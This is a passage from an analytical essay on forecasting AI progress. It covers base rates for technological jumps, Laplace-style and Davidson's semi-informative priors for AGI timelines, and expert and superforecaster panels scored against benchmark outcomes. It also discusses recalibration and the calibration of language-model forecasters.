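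The kinds of metric that jumped lend some support to the qualitative claim. Large jumps were common in features like size, but none occurred in the six trends in practical performance, which people presumably tried harder to improve. Six trends are too few to show that jumps in practical performance are rare, though. If 30% of practical performance trends had large jumps, six independent ones would still contain none about 12% of the time.

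Besides using the historical count, Shah and colleagues searched for AI tasks on which a larger model went straight from guessing to more than 90% accuracy, and found only a few. Their two examples, both from successive GPT models, involved roughly ten times as much training compute or more. This evidence is closer to what they need because it relates jumps to an input. But it too comes from a search of published cases, without a count of all the tasks and model generations in which a jump could have happened.

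Without a number, the argument is harder to test. A reader could take "relatively low" to mean 1% or 20%, and those probabilities warrant different amounts of preparation. Shah and colleagues themselves say that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. They could have given a range and explained its width, or said how frequent jumps would have to be to make their plan unsafe.

### A sample that would permit one

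To estimate a base rate, researchers would define a population of trends, such as every performance record in a set of reference books, and then sample from it at random. Before looking at the data, they would fix the period, how large a change counts as a jump, and the rule for extending the earlier trend. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs come close to this, but they include sudden breaks in the overall forecast errors and leave out technologies that did not improve.

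For AI, the researchers would plot progress against compute or research effort as well as time, and might define a jump as a multiple of the expected improvement rather than a number of years. People who have not seen the next data point could judge how clear the earlier trend was, so that a dramatic jump would not influence the decision about whether it was robust.

Researchers could build on Sempere's ratings by measuring all 12 technologies that Sempere rated as big jumps and a random 12 of the other 38. Suppose they confirm five jumps in the first group and find one in the second. Scaling that one up to all 38 gives about three, so the estimate is roughly 8 in 50, or 16%. Under Sempere's assumption that there are none among the 38, the estimate would be 10%.

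The sample would have to be large. If 5% of trends contain a jump, a hundred independent trends would yield about five, but the count could easily be two or eight by chance. If each trend has a 0.1% chance of a jump per year, researchers would need 10,000 trend-years of data to expect ten jumps, such as a century of records for each of a hundred trends.

Missing data may be the greatest obstacle, and AI Impacts gives it as one reason for not attempting such an estimate. Researchers can't just replace a technology that lacks records with one that has them, because well-documented technologies may jump more or less often than others. Suppose they draw 100 technologies, find usable data for 60, and see that three of those jumped. The share of all 100 that jumped could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 40 did, to 43%, if all of them did. To narrow that range, researchers would have to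 search harder for the missing records or find a reason to believe that the 40 resemble the 60.

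## AGI: probabilities from decades without a success

AI Impacts had at least some jumps to count, but by 2020 the record for AGI was 64 years without a success. Researchers had founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, with AGI among its central aims. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson asked what probability such a record supports. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

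Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she learned how much time, research and computation had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived, but nothing about what AI systems could do. He wanted to know what probability she should give to AGI by 2036.

### Laplace's answer

Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial. After 64 failures in 64 trials, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/66. Each further failure lowers it slightly, so the chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI within 16 years.

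Davidson rejects this figure mainly because the rule starts from 50%. The rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Jeffreys' prior gives 82% for ten years, which is hardly better. People already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. If the starting probability is far too high, 64 failures do not bring it down far enough. Similar reasoning would suggest that a building that has stood for one month will stand for about another month, although most buildings last much longer.

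The length of a trial is also arbitrary. With monthly trials, the rule gives a 99% chance of AGI in the first ten years, and with two-year trials it gives 83%.

### Removing the length of a trial

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, solved the problem of trial length. They imagine a region where seismologists have recorded no earthquakes for a decade. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her colleague counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The two seismologists disagree because their priors gave a quiet decade different chances, 1/2 for the first and 1/11 for the second.

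Sevilla and Erdil assume instead that events arrive independently at a constant but unknown rate, λ, in continuous time. They look for a prior over λ that stays the same whether one measures time in months or years, and only a prior proportional to 1/λ does. After S events in T years, this prior gives a chance of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that the next t years will bring none. If S is 0, the formula gives 1 however large t is, which would mean that an event without precedent can never happen. They therefore add one virtual success, like the imaginary success in Laplace's rule:

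chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

This version applies when the forecaster chose the observation period without regard to the events. If she started it at the first recorded event, the exponent is −S, because the period was bound to contain that event, which therefore provides no evidence about the rate.

The virtual success can matter even when there are real ones. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in the roughly 12 years from the first of them to mid-2022. Sevilla and Erdil leave out the virtual success in this example and calculate a 62% chance of another by 2030. With it, their recommended formula gives 77%.

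For AGI, S is 0, T is 64 and t is 16, so the chance of no success is (1 + 16/64)^(−1), or 80%. The forecast is still 20% because one-year trials are already short compared with 64 years, and shortening them further hardly changes the answer. The whole 20% comes from the virtual success, and half a virtual success would give 11%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. They refer readers to priors like Davidson's.

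### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but makes the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how strongly she holds to that starting value as failures accumulate. She also has to choose a start date for the count and a definition of a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

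1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1, which gives a 1/66 chance of success on the next trial after 64 failures. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success gives 1/364. When v = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next t trials is t/(N − 1 + n + t). With N = 300 and n = 64, the chance over 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%.

| First-trial probability | Next year, after 64 failures | Next year, after 70 failures | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
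|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 1/72 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 1/120 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 1/170 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 1/370 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1/1,070 | 1.5% |

A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, so the 64 real failures have little effect. Before any research, this prior gives a 5.1% chance of AGI in the first 16 years; after the 64 failures, it gives 4.2% for the next 16. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures reduce the 16-year chance from 94% to 20%. With the 1/300 prior, six more failures, for 2020 to 2025, lower the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370.

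In this model, decades without success cannot by themselves justify a very low probability of AGI, though people often cite them to argue that it must be far off. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must either have thought in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries or have evidence other than the count of failures.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With one virtual success, the next-trial probability falls to 1/150 after 50 failures and to 1/200 after 100. With 0.1 virtual successes, it falls to 1/600 after 50 failures. Davidson finds this drop too large, because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising if each trial has a 1% chance of success. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/110 after 100 failures. He finds this drop too small, because 100 failures in a row would have only about a 37% chance at that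 success rate. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, raising the number of virtual successes from 0.5 to 1 raises the 16-year forecast only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

Starting the count in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the same forecast to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%. But this longer count gives a year in antiquity as much weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the forecast is 3.1%.

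### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability has the greatest influence on the result, and Davidson took it from four reference classes.

He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-year probability of 1/300. An optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years corresponds to 1/50.

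Davidson uses another class to check that the method would not predict too many breakthroughs. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and the expected number of successes within ten years is below 0.5, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. A third class contains past technologies that transformed work and society. Assuming there have been two, he gets an upper limit of 1/130. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an open one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

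He combined the four by judgement into a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary, gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

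The reference class problem therefore also affects the choice of prior. Laplace's rule needs no reference class for its prior but gives an absurd starting value. A sensible starting value requires a class of comparable projects, and the available classes are small, poorly documented or not very comparable.

### Counting research or computation instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI presumably offers more chance of success than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, so that every doubling of the total counts the same. Counting each researcher's year of work as a trial instead would raise the forecast from 20% to 71% under Laplace's rule, and would treat the millionth year of work as being as valuable as the tenth.

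To set the first-trial probability, he assumes that his calendar-year figures suit a field that grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. He estimates that AI research grows at about 11% a year. At that rate it doubles about two and a half times as often, so he counts each calendar year as two and a half trials. The 64 failures become 160, the next 16 years become 40 trials, and the forecast is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but when the first-trial probability is low, the added trials raise the forecast more than the added failures lower it.

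For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson starts from what one dollar bought in 1956 and ends with OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Since the price of computation also fell by 11 orders of magnitude, the total increase was nearly 18. By 2036 he expected another 3.3 orders of magnitude if spending on the largest system reached $100 million, or 6.3 if it reached $100 billion.

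He set the first-trial probability for computation in several ways. In one, he assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a system uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. This gives 8.9% for the lower spending and 16% for the higher. In another, he assumed an even chance by the time a system uses as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. These forecasts are higher despite the larger threshold, at 13% and 22%, because he starts this count at 10²¹ operations. AI developers had only recently passed that level, so the count includes hardly any failures.

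| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine these, Davidson gave 30% initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated the weights on the failures up to 2020, which reduced the weight on versions of the model that had made AGI likely by then. The adjustment is usually small. Suppose someone gives 20% to "impossible" and the rest to the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Under that model, 64 years without AGI has a probability of 82%, so the weight on "impossible" rises only to 23%.

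His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He got the ends of the range by choosing several inputs pessimistically or optimistically at once, and he gave no confidence level for it. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the central estimate falls to 4.6%, largely because fewer years remain.

### Objections to the model

In an online discussion of the framework, a critic called it nonsense to assume that every trial has the same chance of success. The critic argued that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, because the chance of success was zero until other discoveries made the bulb possible. Success then became nearly inevitable, so the critic saw no sense in speaking of a first trial whose probability bears on all the later ones. Another participant replied that Edison tested thousands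 of filament materials with roughly the same chance of success each time. The critic accepted this for Edison's own search but pointed out that others had been making electric lights for decades before it.

Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic but argues that this makes little difference. He compared his model with one in which AGI requires 100 independent achievements, keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The yearly chance then starts near zero but exceeds the simple model's within about 50 years, and the forecast for 2036 is 6.9% instead of 4.2%. He also suggests treating the model as a distribution over the total effort required, without reference to trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 years.

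This answers the complaint about the first trial, but the comparison holds only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many achievements remain. Suppose she knows that three independent ones are missing. If she applies Laplace's rule to 64 years of failure at each, each has about a 20% chance of arriving within 16 years, and the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If she sees that the last obstacle is about to be overcome, the chance could be far above 20%. The critic's light bulb example is most damaging here, because the record contains only failures just before the threshold, as it did a century earlier.

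The isolated forecaster can't see such a threshold, because she knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point for people who would then consider other evidence. He writes that the framework is of little use where people can measure progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high, given the limits of existing systems. Someone relying on the count alone would also not know that, between early 2023 and early 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew from about four minutes to about 12 hours.

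A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to combine the count with evidence of progress. Suppose she starts from 4.6% and judges the progress she has seen to be ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Her probability rises to about 33%. If she judges it only twice as likely, her probability rises to about 9%. Leaving progress out is defensible as a first step, but updating on it can matter far more, and the count does not help her choose between a factor of two and a factor of ten.

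One of the three academics who reviewed the report objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although we know much more about the first. He preferred a set of weighted probability distributions, with a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence. He also doubted that anyone could list all the relevant factors, and asked whether the author would bet large sums on his ranges.

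The reply was that averaging suits people who maximise expected value, and that the choice matters for those who do not. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. One of five equally weighted views is that AGI is near. Someone who maximises expected value needs only the average for this decision, and will not invest, because investing has an expected value of 3/5. Someone who wants to limit her worst regret will invest, because the most she could regret investing is 1, if AGI is far away, and the most she could regret not investing is 2, if it is near. She needs to know that the views disagree, which she can't tell from a single figure of 8%.

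### What could be tested

Whether AGI arrives by 2036 will provide little evidence about the method. Suppose one forecaster gave it an 8% chance and another used Laplace's rule to get 20%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the outcome will favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.15 (92% against 80%). If it does, the outcome will favour Laplace's rule by a factor of 2.5, which is still weak evidence for a rule that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year.

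Davidson proposes testing his method on other technologies by listing those that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking whether the method would have been calibrated, but he leaves this for future work. A researcher would have to take the list from documents of the time, because a list made in hindsight would favour the technologies that worked. The researcher would also have to set the first-trial probability using only what people knew in 1920.

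Suppose she found a hundred goals that people had pursued for 64 years without success. Laplace's rule predicts that people would achieve about 20 of these goals in the next 16 years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 predicts about four. If the goals were independent, chance would typically shift these counts by about four and two respectively, so the test could easily tell the predictions apart. It could not distinguish 1/300 from 1/200, which predicts about six. Wars and changes in research funding affect many goals at once, so the effective number of cases would be below a hundred. Even good calibration on these goals would not show whether AGI belongs with them.

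For AGI, even the count of failures is now in doubt, because people in 2026 disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Someone who thinks it has not can record 70 failures up to the end of 2025 and give the next year a 1/370 chance, while someone who thinks it has would record a success and have nothing left to forecast. They may agree about what current systems can do and disagree only about what "virtually any cognitive task" requires. Davidson acknowledges that his way of choosing inputs may not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI, but such a change can now decide whether the latest trial counts as a failure. A forecaster who wants anyone to be able to score her probability has to specify in advance which tasks a system must do, how well and at what cost.

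## Forecasting panels: judgement in place of a formula

Forecasters who use Davidson's count of failed years must still judge how much recent progress should raise the probability of AGI. Forecasting panels collect many such judgements. Their organisers show people the relevant records and trends, ask each person for a probability or a range, combine the answers, and later score them against the outcomes. No formula connects the past cases to the answers, so this scoring is the main way to find out whether a panel's probabilities can be trusted.

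### How the LEAP panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and contributors to leading models. Members of the public and superforecasters also answer the questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

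Each question comes with background information, a historical value if there is one, and rules for deciding the outcome. If the question asks for a quantity, the forecaster gives her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. One question asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's 50th percentile was 18% and her 25th was 9%, so she saw a one-in-four chance of a share below 9%. The organisers base rewards on proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

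The historical value shown to experts can affect their forecasts. For work hours, they saw a figure of 2%, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. If they reached their 18% forecast by assuming the share would grow ninefold, the newer figure would have led them to forecast 37%. If they reached it by adding 16 percentage points, they would have forecast 20%.

LEAP usually reports a weighted median of the experts' answers. The weights make the panel resemble the people first invited in age, experience, employer and other traits, and count each of the four professions equally. Murphy and colleagues found that this weighting made little difference.

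A median doesn't show how much experts disagree. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. To show the disagreement, Murphy and colleagues also mix the experts' individual distributions into one. Suppose half of a panel expects a score of 10%, the other half expects 30%, and every member's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points. Individual uncertainty and disagreement each contribute a variance of 100, so the mixture has a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. The split is similar in LEAP's questions, where disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%. Someone who adopted a typical expert's range would therefore ignore about half of the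 variation.

*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) used three datasets to compare a number of the many other ways to pool forecasts. Most beat the simple average and the median, but most also performed about equally well, so choosing among them may matter less than pooling at all.

Pooling forecasts cannot correct a misunderstanding about what the forecasters predicted. LEAP asked what panelists would say in 2030 about whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, including 23% for rapid progress. The blogger titotal criticised this reading in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is certain that progress will be rapid may still expect many panelists to call it moderate. According to comments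 on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers revised their report after the criticism.

### Forecasts and outcomes

LEAP is too recent for many of its questions to have outcomes, but two short-term ones already have informative results. In late 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, so the result for 2026 will be at least that high.

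The Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast corresponds to solving about two. A model with a 20% chance on each problem would solve at least five about 16% of the time, and the question asked for the best score of any model, which is more likely to be high by luck than a single model's score. The median forecast was clearly too low for that question, but the result is weaker evidence that experts misjudged the models' underlying ability.

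The second question was about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

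Simple extrapolation would have given higher forecasts than the experts did. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.7 hours by the end of the year at METR's long-run doubling time of 197 days, or to 5.8 hours at the 131-day doubling time measured since 2023. The actual 80% horizon has probably already passed the experts' median forecast. Second-hand reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If that is right, and its success rate falls with task length as slowly as that of Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about 4 hours.

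Earlier panels also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind. The median forecast for the best score on MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. Two of the four outcomes that year fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been calibrated and the outcomes independent, the probability of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

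In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 questions with known outcomes. Forecasters gave low probabilities to the AI results that occurred, as the table shows.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
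|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across all 38 questions, the panel's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes the success of simple algorithms partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so the comparison may have little relevance to fast-moving AI benchmarks.

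A panel with different members did better at forecasting benchmark results. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the main numerical results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

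| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given as the starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
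| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting point. The OpenAI figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

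### Low medians and poor calibration

A calibrated forecaster's medians are too low half the time, so a low median does not by itself show poor calibration. In the 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark scores exceeded the median forecast. If each score independently had an even chance of exceeding its median forecast, at least four would do so 19% of the time.

Testing calibration requires checking the rest of the distribution over many questions. About half of the outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, or about 20 of 40, give or take three, if the questions are independent. If only ten fall inside and the rest are evenly divided above and below, her medians are fine but her ranges are too narrow. If nearly all the misses are above, she has also placed her ranges too low.

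The 2025 survey also included yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But with only three questions, a well-calibrated panel could easily get a score this poor by chance.

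Forecasts about the same year of AI progress also tend to be right or wrong together. Shortly after the 2025 survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Anyone who had not foreseen o3 had forecasts that were too low on both benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they reflect one general capability. Dozens of questions about one year's benchmarks may therefore amount to only a few independent tests.

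In the 2022 tournament, the strength of the evidence for poor calibration depends heavily on how closely the four AI outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the evidence would be overwhelming. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. That is still a bad result for the superforecasters, but a calibrated forecaster will occasionally get one like it. For the experts, the two figures are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

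LEAP can learn more by asking about different years and about outcomes with different causes, such as regulation or hiring. Even so, by the end of the decade the panel will have experienced only a few years of AI progress.

### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors follow a stable pattern, someone else can correct her probabilities. Platt scaling does this with a curve fitted to her past forecasts and their outcomes. It works with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

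corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a

The constant c raises or lowers all the probabilities, and a controls how far they are from 50%. When c is 1, values of a above 1 push all the probabilities towards 0 or 100%, which forecasters call extremising, and values below 1 pull them towards 50%.

Suppose events a forecaster gave a 60% chance happened 69% of the time, and events she gave an 80% chance happened 94% of the time. She was too cautious, and squaring her odds (a = 2) corrects both figures. For example, 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and squaring gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. The table shows this correction next to the opposite one, for an overconfident forecaster.

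| Stated probability | Corrected for caution (a = 2) | Corrected for overconfidence (a = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 30% | 16% | 40% |
| 60% | 69% | 55% |
| 80% | 94% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 75% |

On new questions of the same kind, correcting her 80% forecasts to 94% would improve her expected Brier score from 0.076 to 0.056. But on questions where 80% was already right, the same correction would worsen her expected score from 0.16 to 0.18.

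Pooled forecasts may need extremising even if every panel member is calibrated. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and three forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each gives a probability of 67%, so their average is also 67%. Someone who knew all three pieces would put the odds at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is the average corrected with a = 3. If all three forecasters had instead read the same report, 67% would be right and a should be 1. The best correction therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. If a was estimated from a panel of people in different professions, it may be too high for a panel whose members all follow the same benchmarks.

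Recalibration also needs varied outcomes. Fitting c only to the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament, all of which happened, would push c up without limit and turn every probability into 100%. The same panel's forecasts for climate technology need a correction in the other direction.

### AI forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions, which makes their errors easier to measure. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. Another copy looks into their disagreements and produces a single probability, which the system adjusts with Platt scaling.

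Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, for example giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Simple extremising often improved the forecasts considerably. But correcting 60% to 85% would require setting a to about 4.3, which would also turn 80% into 99.7%. A curve therefore has to fit many forecasts at different levels of confidence.

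On a public set of questions, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. It did slightly worse than prediction markets on a harder set of 1,610 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven analyses, argues against trusting claims of parity that rest on questions with known outcomes, because information about the answers can leak into the test. In live contests, professional forecasters outscored bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Alur and colleagues screened for leaks and also report competitive results on live markets, but from a small sample.

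When models forecast quantities, they have the opposite problem and are overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) let 11 models search older news articles and asked them for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the true value only 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's did so 61.5% of the time. A correction that increased confidence, as extremising does for probabilities, would make these intervals even narrower.

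The two studies used different models and questions, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. Even within the second study, no single correction works for every model or every size of answer. If forecast errors are normally distributed, a model with 79.1% coverage needs intervals about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and one with 61.5% needs them about 1.9 times as wide. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%, so a factor of 1.3 would be enough. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and would need a factor of at least 1.8. A correction learned on small answers would therefore leave the intervals for large ones too narrow.

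### From short-term questions to AGI

LEAP's forecasters have also given probabilities for AGI, which the panel defines as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though the result is approximate because the medians come from separate answers. Davidson's count gave about 8% by 2036, but he defined AGI differently and left out all evidence of progress.

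Nobody can yet test such probabilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that there are no resolved forecasts of AGI's arrival from which to judge calibration. Language models largely drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. They cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. Most of the 95 were informal and had vague targets, so they are a poor guide to how a panel would do with precise questions.

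Definitions alone can move the forecasts by decades. In a survey that the review discusses, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues also doubt that calibration on short, precise questions carries over to AGI. Forecasters may learn how far to trust a trend from frequent benchmark results, but they get no such feedback on an event decades away. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between members' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. So short-term scores have not identified a group whose long-term views are more reliable, and they can't show whether one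 exists, because the long-term outcomes are unknown.

According to the review, there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts relative to superforecasters on AGI, because one group's expertise is in the subject and the other's is in forecasting. Short-term results give only limited help. The two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which favours equal weights. But the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If these outcomes are treated as independent, together they favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but if they amount to a single test, the factor is only two to four.

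The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 5%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%. Giving the experts three times the superforecasters' weight raises the average to 7%.
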